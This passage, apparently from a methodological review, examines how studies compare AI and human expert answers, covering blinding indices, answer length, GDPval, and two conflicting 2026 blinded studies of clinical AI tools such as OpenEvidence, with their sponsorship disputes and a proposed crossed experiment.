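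The AI's answers scored higher on every topic. The difference was largest for interpreting glucose readings (1.01 points) and smallest for long-term goals (0.42) and problems with devices (0.49). Safety ratings were almost identical, with three "major concern" flags for each source.

The instructions may partly explain the pattern in the table. Guo and colleagues told the AI to use warm language, connect its advice to the patient's profile and glucose patterns, and give specific, practical guidance. These are close to the three qualities on which it had its largest leads. They asked the clinicians to write in plain English, as they would to a patient in routine practice. The study therefore compared a system set up for this task with specialists following their usual habits. A fairer test of ability would have given both sides the same instructions, including the scoring criteria.

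The confidence interval around the 0.78 is probably too narrow, because the statistical model had no term for how much each rater favoured the AI's answers. The human answers came from only six authors, so they are a small sample of what specialists write.

### Whether the blinding held

The raters guessed the source correctly 697 times, guessed wrongly 100 times and answered "not sure" 67 times. They were right in 87.5% of their definite guesses, compared with about half expected by chance. Five raters were right in 82% to 100% of their definite guesses, and one was right in exactly half.

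A percentage based only on definite guesses ignores how often people were unsure. Bang's blinding index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed in 2004 for drug trials, includes those answers:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "not sure"

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number, and −1 if everyone guesses wrongly. For the diabetes study it is (697 − 100) / 864, or 0.69. By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.2 suggests that blinding has failed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, even the least successful rater recognised 69 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, which gives an index of 0.97 for that rater.

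Bang's index is meant to be calculated separately for each source, because pooling can hide a bias. If raters called every answer AI-written, the index would be 1 for the AI's answers and −1 for the clinicians', and the pooled index would be 0. In this study, the two sources supplied equal numbers of answers, so the pooled index of 0.69 is the average of their separate indices. Neither index can exceed 1, so neither can be lower than about 0.38, and the raters must have recognised both kinds of answer more often than they would by chance.

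An older index, from James and colleagues in 1996, gives one figure for a whole study. It ranges from 0 if every guess is right to 1 if every rater is unsure, and random guessing scores 0.5. It gives much more credit for "not sure" answers, so a study in which most raters decline to guess can score well even if the few who do guess are nearly always right.

### What gave the source away

Raters could have identified the source from length alone, since the AI's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Guo and colleagues had suggested, but not required, 150 to 250 words for the clinicians and had set no length for the AI. One clinician averaged 191 words, while the other five averaged about 49.

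A rough calculation from these averages and their spread suggests that a rater who called every answer over 150 words AI-written would have been right about 87% of the time, almost exactly as often as the actual raters were. The raters may have used other clues, such as the AI's consistently warm tone, but length alone would have been enough. Seeing the answers together would also have helped, because a rater who recognised the AI's answer could infer that a clinician had written the other.

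Guo and colleagues tested whether length explained the scores and found no significant association between word count and overall quality. This is weak evidence, because few human answers were long enough to compare with the AI's. Longer clinician answers scored lower on empathy, by about 0.24 points per extra 100 words. But one person probably wrote most of the long answers, and their style may have mattered more than length.

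The comparison with individual clinicians is more informative. The AI's scores tended to be higher than those of each of the six clinicians, including the one who wrote nearly as much as the AI. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although one clinician is too little evidence to be sure.

### Whether correct guesses mean biased scores

In drug trials, patients who recover often guess that they received the real drug. Their guesses may be right because the drug worked, not because anyone revealed who was taking it. In 2010, the CONSORT group stopped asking trial researchers to report tests of blinding, partly because of doubts about what the tests show.

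The same could happen with chatbots. A specialist who expects AI to write thorough, kind answers may guess that an AI wrote an answer because they rated it highly. In the Hannover study, poor quality could have revealed that an AI wrote some of the answers. ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, an error that a clinical pharmacologist would be unlikely to attribute to a colleague.

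Guo and colleagues published each rater's scores according to which source the rater believed had written the answer. These scores cannot show whether belief influenced the ratings. Raters usually identified the source correctly, so the answers they attributed to the AI would have scored higher even if belief had no influence. The 100 answers that raters misidentified are the most useful for testing this. If the clinicians' answers that raters mistook for the AI's scored no better than the clinicians' other answers of similar length, belief probably had little effect.

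If believing that an AI wrote an answer adds a fixed amount to its score, compared with believing that a clinician wrote it, and "not sure" adds half as much, then with a pooled index of 0.69, only 69% of that amount would appear as a difference between the two sources. The belief would have to add about 1.1 points on a five-point scale to produce the whole gap of 0.78.

That would be a large bias in favour of AI, and some evidence suggests that the bias is usually against AI. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants gave higher empathy scores to answers they believed came from a physician, whatever the true source. These participants were members of the public, not diabetes specialists, but the finding makes it harder to attribute the AI's lead to favouritism.

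Failed blinding is more worrying in the Hannover study, where the raters were again coauthors and a prejudice against AI would have shifted the scores in the direction observed. But a preference of 97% to 100% is too extreme for prejudice alone to explain, and the errors in ChatGPT's answers were real. Source guesses are easier to interpret if researchers ask raters for a reason with each one, because "it was too long" and "it was the better answer" would have different implications for the blinding.

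### GDPval

GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, is the main example outside medicine. It has 1,320 tasks, and the published comparisons use 220 of them. In one task, described on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to use notes and screenshots to produce an illustrated guide to managing reservations.

The professionals who supplied the tasks and the human work had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI paid them, and they had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. The tasks took them about seven hours on average. Their work is a much stronger comparison than a volunteer's reply on a forum. It may even have had an advantage over the AI's, because they knew exactly what they meant by their own requests.

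In the original study, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task, and three experts compared each result with the human work. This gave nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. These comparisons are far from independent because they came from only 220 tasks. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a verdict on any single piece of work is also uncertain.

The experts' written reasons showed that models with similar totals could have different strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 did best on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when a prompt told it to check its work, including by converting documents to images and inspecting them, so a model's result depends partly on how much effort researchers put into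 instructing it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate the tasks GPT-5 had lost. In about 48% of the new ratings, the experts judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, in 26% bad and in 3% catastrophic. In the remaining 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and judged GPT-5's work better. Because they re-examined only its losses, any change of verdict could only favour GPT-5, so the 23% does not show that its original win rate was too low. Re-rating its wins would presumably have reversed some of those too.

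The top model's share of wins and ties has kept rising since the 47.6% of October 2025 and the roughly 74% that followed. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave these later figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Newer models have since overtaken these, but the benchmark tables in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, include no GDPval score.

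Counting ties as successes inflates the models' scores. Patwardhan and colleagues treat 50% as parity with professionals, but if a model and a professional were equally good and tied 10% of the time, the model would win or tie 55% of comparisons. A model that scores 85% wins far more often than it loses, unless ties are extremely common. But a score that high leaves little room to measure further improvement, and if researchers replaced the human work with a stronger opponent's, the score would no longer show how models compare with people.

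GDPval also gives the models everything they need in a single request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, someone would normally ask for the missing details, but the models can't do that in this test.

### Conversations of several turns

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, compared replies throughout a longer conversation, a negotiation training exercise in which a learner talks to a simulated character. Professional designers had written the character's 23 replies. A version of Llama 3, trained on 90 similar exercises, generated an alternative to each one.

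The 38 raters were not experts. Each judged only 11 or 12 of the turns, to limit fatigue. At every turn they saw the two replies in random order and chose the one that fitted the conversation better. Afterwards they scored both replies on six qualities.

Most raters preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns. The model's reply won 68% of the votes at its best turn and 5% at its worst, so a study that used a single turn could have favoured either side. The model's scores also fell relative to those of the human replies as the conversation went on. For overall quality, the drop was about 0.03 points per turn, or about 0.6 points on a five-point scale between the first turn and the last. The votes showed no statistically significant decline, so the evidence for a widening gap comes only from the scores.

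The conversation followed a script whichever reply the raters preferred. Even if the model wrote something confusing, the learner's next line stayed the same, and the model continued from the designers' version of the conversation. This kept the two replies comparable at every turn, but it also prevented mistakes from building up as they might in real use and the model from recovering by answering a follow-up question. To study either, researchers would have to let each conversation develop from the model's own replies and ask raters to compare whole transcripts.

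Lu and colleagues also interviewed two of the company's designers, who favoured short replies with the main point near the start. Patients with a worrying symptom may want something different, so a preference for long answers in medical studies may not apply in other settings.

### What the raters can judge

All these studies measure how good a text seems to its readers. This works well for judging clarity or tone, but less well for accuracy, because raters can miss errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the rater with 23 years' experience found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, while a doctor with four years' experience found them in 23. If the senior rater was right every time, the junior one missed at least 16 faulty answers. Both still almost always preferred the physicians' answers, so their votes did not reveal this difference.

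Checking accuracy requires a reference, such as a guideline or an agreed list of facts, and a decision about what counts as an error. The Hannover raters sometimes counted missing information as an error, which partly explains why they found errors in 6% to 17% of the physicians' answers. The physicians' three most serious errors were all omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT's most serious errors included recommending a blood test that does not work for the drugs in question.

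High scores also do not show that an answer helps anyone. The patients in the diabetes study were invented, and no real patient read the answers. The specialists were predicting how a patient would feel when they scored empathy, and what a patient could manage to do when they scored next steps. To test these predictions, researchers would need to give real patients one kind of answer or the other at random, then measure what they understood, what they did and whether their blood sugar improved.

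### Choosing the professionals

The result of a comparison depends as much on the human answers as on the AI's. The studies differ widely in how much work went into them:

| Study | Human work | Length (human / AI) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteers' replies on a public forum | 52 / 211 words | Raters preferred the AI in 78.6% of judgements |
| Guo and colleagues | Specialists' answers, written for the study | 73 / 211 words | AI scored 0.78 points higher out of 5 |
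| *Human vs. artificial intelligence* | Hospital advice approved by a senior physician | 77 / 186 words (medians) | Raters preferred the physicians in 97% to 100% of cases |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Paid professionals' work, about seven hours per task | Not comparable | Best model won or tied 47.6% in October 2025 |

Unpaid and hurried professionals make a weak comparator because their answers reflect their effort as well as their knowledge. A physician who writes 17 words to a stranger may know everything in ChatGPT's 200-word reply. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, at least 45% of ratings of physicians' Reddit replies were negative in nine of the ten areas assessed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than 90% positive ratings in nine of the ten. Beating replies that raters consider poor is weak evidence that a model matches a good physician.

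Length limits cause a similar problem when professionals must be brief and the AI need not be, because the AI can then cover more and sound kinder. Matching the AI's length to the human's, as Nov and colleagues did, removes this advantage but also makes the AI as brief as a busy clinician. Enforcing the same length range for both is fairer, as long as the range suits the question.

A hurried volunteer can still be the right comparator for some purposes. Someone who would otherwise post on Reddit wants to know whether a chatbot would give them a better answer than the forum, and how well the physicians could answer under ideal conditions is irrelevant to that choice. But the same result is not evidence that AI knows more medicine or cares more about patients.

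Researchers should therefore report how long the professionals spent, whether anyone paid them and what instructions they received. They could also include two sets of human answers, one written at normal speed and one with time for research and a colleague's review, to show how much of the AI's lead is due to the professionals' haste. Commissioning these answers is expensive, while replies that volunteers have already posted on a forum are free. In GDPval, the human work took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth about $361 at typical wages, and an expert's first review of a model's work took another 109 minutes.

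## Two blinded studies of medical AI tools with opposite results

In June 2026, two American teams published randomised, blinded comparisons of AI tools for doctors and reached opposite results. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues found that physicians scored general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above two products made for clinicians (*General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, 2026). Later that month, Feng and colleagues found that physicians preferred one of those products, OpenEvidence, to general models from the same three companies.

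OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature. It is free to verified American clinicians and carries advertising. The other product, UpToDate Expert AI, belongs to Wolters Kluwer Health and requires a subscription. Such tools usually retrieve passages from guidelines and journals and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Eric Oermann, the first study's senior author, says in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that these tools can retrieve the wrong references.

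| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from a hospital's GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence's platform |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Other systems | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI, Google AI Overview | OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to questions by specialty |
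| Task | Score an answer from 1 to 4 | Compare two answers in five steps |
| Judgements | 1,800 | 1,156 |
| Format | As each system produced it | Identical rendering |
| Agreement | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 | Weighted kappa of 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence |

### The hospital's queries

Clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, can ask questions of a private version of GPT. Vishwanath and colleagues sampled 100 of these questions, removed identifying details and gave them to six systems. One, included as a free baseline, was Google AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results.

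Three physicians, chosen at random from the 12, scored each answer without knowing its source. They rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged harmful content and invented facts. Each physician scored about 150 answers. The journal's published *Peer Review File* gives these averages:

| System | Average score (1 to 4) | How the researchers obtained answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.62 | API |
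| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | API |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | API |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | Browser |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | Browser |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | Browser |

An API lets software send questions directly to a model. Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the queries, Google AI Overview 6%, and the others 1% to 3%.

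The physicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of scores for the same answer were within one point of each other. On a four-point scale, random scoring can also produce a high percentage within one point. For example, if two raters scored at random, each giving 55% of answers a 4, 32% a 3, 11% a 2 and 2% a 1, their scores would be within one point of each other 84% of the time. These scores would average 3.4, about the same as the real ones.

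Agreement was better when Vishwanath and colleagues reduced the scale to acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2). The prevalence-adjusted kappa was then 0.55 to 0.83, which means that two raters agreed on about 78% to 92% of answers. The physicians also ranked the six systems fairly similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.65 (0 means no agreement between rankings and 1 means identical rankings). All 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools, so the result does not depend on one or two unusual raters, but a taste that all 12 shared could still have produced it.

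### OpenEvidence's queries

Feng and colleagues started with more than seven million queries that American physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14. They excluded follow-up questions and requests for tasks such as translation, then sampled separately from each specialty. Half of the sampled questions contained information about a patient. A language model then lightly reworded each question to protect privacy.

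The study randomly assigned each physician to see all answers either as plain text or with citations. The software chose up to 18 questions at random from the physician's specialty. For each question, it randomly drew two of the four systems and randomly decided which answer to label A. OpenEvidence appeared in 64% of the comparisons because Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate precisely how it compared with the general models. The physicians compared the two answers on five qualities, using a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The statistician fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

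The table gives OpenEvidence's average win difference against the other three systems, in percentage points. The rows for length and prior use combine physicians who saw citations with those who did not.

| Comparisons included | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality | Completeness | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text (main result) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
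| With citations | 35.7 | 46.2 | 59.3 | 51.6 | 59.7 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9 | 43.6 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 43.5 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 12.1 | 28.1 |
| Rater used OpenEvidence | 33.8 | 41.2 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Rater did not use OpenEvidence | 22.6 | 28.7 | 44.3 | 30.6 | 33.7 |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 24.7 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 25.3 |
| Only "much better" counted as a win | 9.6 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 11.8 |

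All of these leads are statistically significant. In the main analysis, GPT-5.5 did worst, with win differences from −18 to −30. Claude Opus 4.8's ranged from −1.5 to −14, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were close to zero.

Resampling physicians instead of questions left OpenEvidence's leads almost unchanged. In that check, the general models' figures fell by up to 6.5 points, although resampling should not change the estimates themselves. The four systems' figures also no longer add up to zero, so the check may have omitted the correction for how often each general model faced OpenEvidence.

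The specialists agreed with each other only slightly more than the physicians at NYU did, with weighted kappas of 0.09 to 0.38. These kappas are probably based on few comparisons. Each question had 1.9 ratings on average, and two physicians who judged the same question had about a one in ten chance of seeing the same two systems in the same display. By a rough calculation, this would have happened 100 to 150 times in the whole study.

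The physicians who saw plain text rated the quality of sources without seeing any citations, yet OpenEvidence had its largest lead on that scale. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or on their overall impression of the answer. If overall impressions influenced the ratings on every scale, OpenEvidence's five leads are not separate findings.

### Where the questions came from

Clinicians may use a specialised tool and a general chatbot for different purposes, and each study took its questions from a service related to one of the tools it compared. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may favour OpenEvidence for this reason. NYU's questions may favour GPT in the same way, although Gemini scored highest on them.

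Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short, while those in the second study were far longer. The random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues printed does not fit this description well. None has more than 30 words, and one is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

The second study partly tests this explanation. Its physicians also compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI assembled. OpenEvidence still led on all five qualities, so it can lead without questions from its own users. Its lead in accuracy was smaller than on its users' questions (14.1 points compared with 24.7), but chance could explain that difference.

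Vishwanath and colleagues also used HealthBench, taking 500 questions from it, and found that the general models did better. Three language models graded those answers against OpenAI's criteria. General models therefore did better on HealthBench under one method of judging, and OpenEvidence did better under the other. This is evidence that the questions do not fully explain the opposite results, although the two teams may have used different questions from HealthBench, and the models and formatting also differed.

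### Pairs, scores and the choice of qualities

Physicians in the first study scored each answer on its own, while those in the second compared two answers. Comparison can reveal small differences that a four-point scale hides, especially when most answers get a 3 or a 4. In the second study, much of OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy came from answers that physicians considered only somewhat better, since the lead fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points when only "much better" counted as a win.

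Greater sensitivity explains a larger gap but not a reversal. The rating task could reverse the result only if physicians reward different features when comparing answers than when scoring them. This is possible, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench judged the same documents differently under the two methods. Neither medical study can show whether physicians do this, because each used only one method.

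The two teams also asked about different qualities. The first asked about clarity, on which OpenEvidence scored lowest of the six systems (2.84), while the second asked instead about sources and ease of checking. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge" and described its correctness as comparable to that of the other systems.

If the overall score is the plain average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence must also have scored lower than Gemini on at least one quality other than clarity. For clarity alone to explain Gemini's 0.38-point lead, Gemini's clarity score would have to be 4.36, above the maximum of 4.

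The physicians' optional comments suggest which ones. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers, some into more than one category. Those about OpenEvidence mentioned missing clinical content 15 times, missing safety information 12 times and factual errors only 4 times. The studies therefore conflict most clearly on completeness, where OpenEvidence led by 31 points in the second study. The comment counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers devised the categories after reading the comments.

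### Formatting and access

Vishwanath and colleagues kept each system's own formatting because clinicians see it in practice and it affects how clear an answer is. Their physicians seem to have disliked OpenEvidence's formatting, since 13 of the 18 comments about disorganised or hard-to-follow answers were about that system. Poor formatting could also have lowered OpenEvidence's other scores, because important advice is easier to miss in a disorganised answer.

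Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same style, which removed differences in typeface and spacing but not in how each system organised its text. This would have solved OpenEvidence's problem in the first study if the problem was visual, but probably not if it was the order of the content.

How the researchers accessed the systems may matter more than appearance. In the first study, the three systems that they reached through an API took the top three places, and the three that they reached through a browser took the bottom three. The same pattern would arise if the general models were better, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

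Browser versions can have hidden instructions, length limits and different retrieval settings. Copying text from a browser can also damage its layout or cut it short, which is why Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), one paediatrician says he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because its layout suits clinicians. This is only one opinion, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenEvidence's clarity score, the lowest of six systems, unless the answers looked different in the study or physicians' preferences vary widely.

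A third evaluation gives some support to the access explanation. NOHARM is a safety test from the ARISE research network, based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Palmer reports that when ARISE tested four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, through APIs, 2.9% to 5.4% of cases contained severe errors, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The researchers graded possible recommendations for harm instead of asking physicians to choose between two answers. Clinical tools can therefore do better than general models even when a test doesn't use paired comparison or questions from OpenEvidence's platform. NOHARM measures harm, not overall quality, so it does not directly contradict the first study.

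Feng and colleagues randomised only one feature of presentation, whether citations were shown. Showing them raised OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy by 11 points, with a rough confidence interval of 1 to 21, although the text of the answers was the same. The citations may have helped physicians check the claims, or just made the answers look more authoritative. They may also have revealed which system wrote the answer, so Feng and colleagues based their main result on plain text.

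### Length

Longer answers did better in the second study, whichever system wrote them. When a system's answer was the longer of the two, its win difference was 19 to 32 points higher for accuracy and more than 40 points higher for completeness.

Length does not explain all of OpenEvidence's lead, because it was still ahead by 12 to 31 points when its answer was shorter. But the mix of opponents also changed with length. GPT-5.5's confidence intervals are roughly twice as wide for its longer answers as for its shorter ones, which suggests that its answer was usually the shorter one. OpenEvidence was therefore often facing GPT-5.5, the weakest opponent, when its own answer was longer, and more often facing Claude or Gemini when it was shorter. The figures mix the effects of length and opponent, and a model with terms for both would separate them better.

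The first study did not control for answer length, so a preference for long answers could have helped the general models if OpenEvidence's browser version wrote shorter ones. The physicians' comments fit this explanation slightly better than the opposite one, since 15 complained that OpenEvidence left things out and only 4 that it was wordy or wrote for the wrong audience. However, a missing warning is a real fault, whatever the answer's length.

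### Specialty matching

Feng and colleagues gave cardiology questions to cardiologists and skin questions to dermatologists. They say that the first study was not known to have matched physicians to questions by specialty, and that its 12 physicians came from one institution. A specialist may recognise an outdated treatment that other physicians would accept. In the drug-advice study from Hannover, the most experienced rater found far more factual errors than a junior doctor.

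This could explain a reversal if OpenEvidence's answers were more accurate but the general models' answers read better. Physicians outside the specialty would then prefer the general models' answers, while specialists would prefer OpenEvidence's. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took part in neither study, told Spichak that the first study's criteria would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

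Neither team's data can test this explanation. All physicians in the second study judged questions in their own field, so there is no unmatched group to compare them with. The low kappas show that they often disagreed too, but specialists might disagree about close cases and still notice serious errors. Feng and colleagues also warn that matching may improve judgements of accuracy but worsen those of clinical usefulness. Many people who need an answer about skin disease are not dermatologists.

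### Model versions

The first team collected its answers to the hospital's queries in February 2026, and the second used the version of OpenEvidence available on June 15. In between, GPT moved from 5.2 to 5.5 and Claude Opus from 4.6 to 4.8. If newer models are generally better, this should have helped the models compared with OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence may have improved even more, but it has no public version number, so outsiders cannot easily check what changed.

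Gemini provides the best comparison between the studies because both teams used version 3.1 Pro, although the first used a preview. In February, Gemini led OpenEvidence by 0.38 points. In June, OpenEvidence led Gemini by about 19 to 31 points, assuming the gaps between systems add up consistently. A change in Gemini is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal, so either OpenEvidence improved or another difference between the studies affected the results.

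Both teams let the general models search the web and set their temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between runs, to zero. Neither team tailored its prompts closely to each model, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have produced better answers.

### Who answered the survey

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians for the second study. Of these, 214 responded and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. The completion rate was 1.6% among physicians who used OpenEvidence and 1.0% among those who had never had an account.

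Such a low response rate makes it hard to say whom the 149 physicians represent. Those who answer an email from OpenEvidence may like the company or be unusually interested in AI. They were not told which systems they were comparing, but regular users may have recognised OpenEvidence's way of writing. Regular users also probably like the kind of answer it gives, since they chose the tool.

Users favoured OpenEvidence more than non-users did, by 11 points for accuracy and 14 for completeness. But non-users also preferred it, by 23 to 44 points depending on the quality rated. Any mixture of the two groups would give it a lead of 23 to 34 points for accuracy, so recruiting too many users cannot explain the result. A hidden difference between the non-users who replied and the thousands who did not could still explain it, but that difference would have to be large.

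The first study's sample was not representative either. Its 12 physicians came from one institution, so they may share training and habits, and some may have grown used to the hospital's GPT service. Their unanimous ranking is strong evidence about those 12 people, but weaker evidence about American physicians in general.

### The objections to the first study

The first draft of the article contained no ratings by clinicians. It used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HealthBench, for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only grader. A reviewer objected in the *Peer Review File* that OpenAI had built HealthBench, supplied the grader and made one of the leading models in the comparison. The reviewer also pointed out that the general models might have seen the questions in training and that the two kinds of system had been queried in different ways. The editor asked for a blinded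 evaluation by clinicians.

Vishwanath and colleagues added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three models, but the study was also testing all three. The reviewer still considered this circular and said that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The team agreed and revised the article to say so. It rejected a suggestion to match the answers' length or format, arguing that this would hide real differences in usability. The team responded to the point about access by saying that the clinical tools had no public API.

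OpenEvidence attacked the article soon after publication. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, the company objected that general models had already seen the benchmark questions, that HealthBench rewarded arbitrary matters of style, and that the researchers had added the hospital queries only after reviewers complained. Kucharski checked the last point against the review record and found it accurate. It is a weak criticism of the physicians' ratings, because peer review is meant to get researchers to add better evidence. Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the American medical licensing exam.

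The company also objected that the team had not clearly explained how it selected the hospital queries, and that NYU's doctors were developing their own clinical model. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and impossible to reproduce. The article's supplement includes the scoring criteria and some sample queries but not the full set, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Two researchers who were not involved still told Spichak that the hospital queries were the most compelling part of the study.

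OpenEvidence also alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked *Nature Medicine* for a retraction and a public apology. It said the authors had requested API access to build a competing product and that the article appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal required. The team had submitted the article on December 1, 2025, so the refusal could have prompted the study only if it came before that date, and even then it would not show that the ratings were wrong.

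### Sponsorship and control of access

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached the second group of researchers three days after the first article appeared. The company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues disclosed all this. None of them worked for the company, and they wrote the statistical plan without its help.

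These safeguards protect the analysis better than the rest of the study. Before the analysis starts, someone has to decide where the questions come from, whom to invite and which version of each product to test, and OpenEvidence had a commercial interest in all three decisions. Feng and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by agreeing on the method with the company beforehand, adding outside questions from HealthBench and publishing all the questions, answers and ratings.

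The first study had no such arrangement with OpenEvidence, which made it independent but left the researchers without an API. They had to type in every question by hand and could not rule out that the browser had affected the answers. Companies that control access can therefore influence the research even if they never see the data.

Companies can also decide which studies take place. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Palmer that the company would give researchers API access "case by case", and only if it could advise them on how to do the work. He ruled out multiple-choice benchmarks and tests whose answers some models had memorised. These objections are scientifically reasonable, but a company can also refuse access to avoid tests it expects to lose. In the NOHARM project, the clinical companies received their own results from an earlier manual test. Four of them, not including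 UpToDate Expert AI, then took part through APIs.

Makers of general models have the same conflict of interest when they write benchmarks. An executive at Wolters Kluwer Health argued that the language models used as graders for HealthBench give higher scores to answers that resemble their own. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that the choice of data, tasks and metrics can lead to misleading conclusions. These choices can favour a sponsor even if no one falsifies a result.

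A sponsor could give up more control by paying an independent body to choose the questions, recruit the raters and query every system. The contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find. If studies were registered publicly before the first rating, readers could see whether a company had started several and released only the one it liked.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

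Differences in access and in the qualities measured seem the most plausible explanations, because both fit the first study's detailed results. Survey response and the source of the questions probably affected the size of OpenEvidence's lead more than its direction. This ranking is tentative because the two studies differed in many ways.

A crossed experiment would vary these features independently, so that every source of questions appears with every format, rating task and kind of rater. Researchers could collect questions from both the hospital and OpenEvidence, put them to all the systems on the same day, and assign the following at random:

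| Feature | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| Presentation | The product's own screen; the browser text in a standard layout; the API text in the same layout |
| Rating task | Two answers compared; answers scored singly |
| Rater | Specialist in the question's field; physician from another field |
| Length | As produced; 150 to 250 words requested |

All physicians would judge the same qualities, including clarity and completeness. The researchers could turn the single scores into votes by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner, so that both rating tasks use the same scale. They should invite users and non-users of OpenEvidence through a neutral organisation, and ask raters to guess each answer's source.

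The results would then point to a cause. If OpenEvidence won on its own questions and lost on the hospital's in every format, the source of the questions would explain the conflict. If it won only with the API text, the explanation would be how the tools were accessed. If specialists preferred it and other physicians did not, the explanation would be whether raters were matched to questions in their specialty. Several features may matter together. For example, layout might sway physicians from other fields more easily than specialists.

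Every judgement would contribute to the test of every feature, so the experiment would not need a very large sample. Assuming the same variance as in the earlier sample-size example, about 370 independent judgements comparing OpenEvidence with a general model would be enough to detect a 25-point change between two equally common versions of a feature. A 10-point change would take about 2,300. Repeated judgements by the same physicians or on the same questions would raise both numbers. Testing whether two features act together would take about four times as many judgements for an effect of the same size.

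Testing all systems on one day would keep model updates from confusing the comparison, but it would not show whether OpenEvidence improved between February and June. To find out, the first team could show physicians its stored February answers alongside new answers to the same queries.

A smaller test could use existing data. Feng and colleagues released their questions and answers, so other researchers could randomly assign specialists and physicians from other fields to score the same answers one at a time from 1 to 4. If the specialists still preferred OpenEvidence and the others did not, matching would be a likely cause of the conflict. If both groups preferred the general models, the rating task would be the suspected cause. If both groups preferred OpenEvidence, neither feature would explain the conflict well, and the next step would be to compare browser and API answers to the hospital's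 queries.

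## Experiments on format, order, length and believed source

The two studies of medical AI tools differed in so many ways that nobody can yet say why their results were reversed. Other researchers have changed one feature of the rating task at a time, which makes each feature's effect much easier to see.

### Comparing documents or scoring them

JudgmentBench (May 2026) tests whether lawyers recognise better work more reliably by comparing documents or by scoring each one against a rubric. Yang and colleagues chose 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as preparing counterarguments to a brief, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three quality levels. The instructions to the model named six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, and asked for all six at the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

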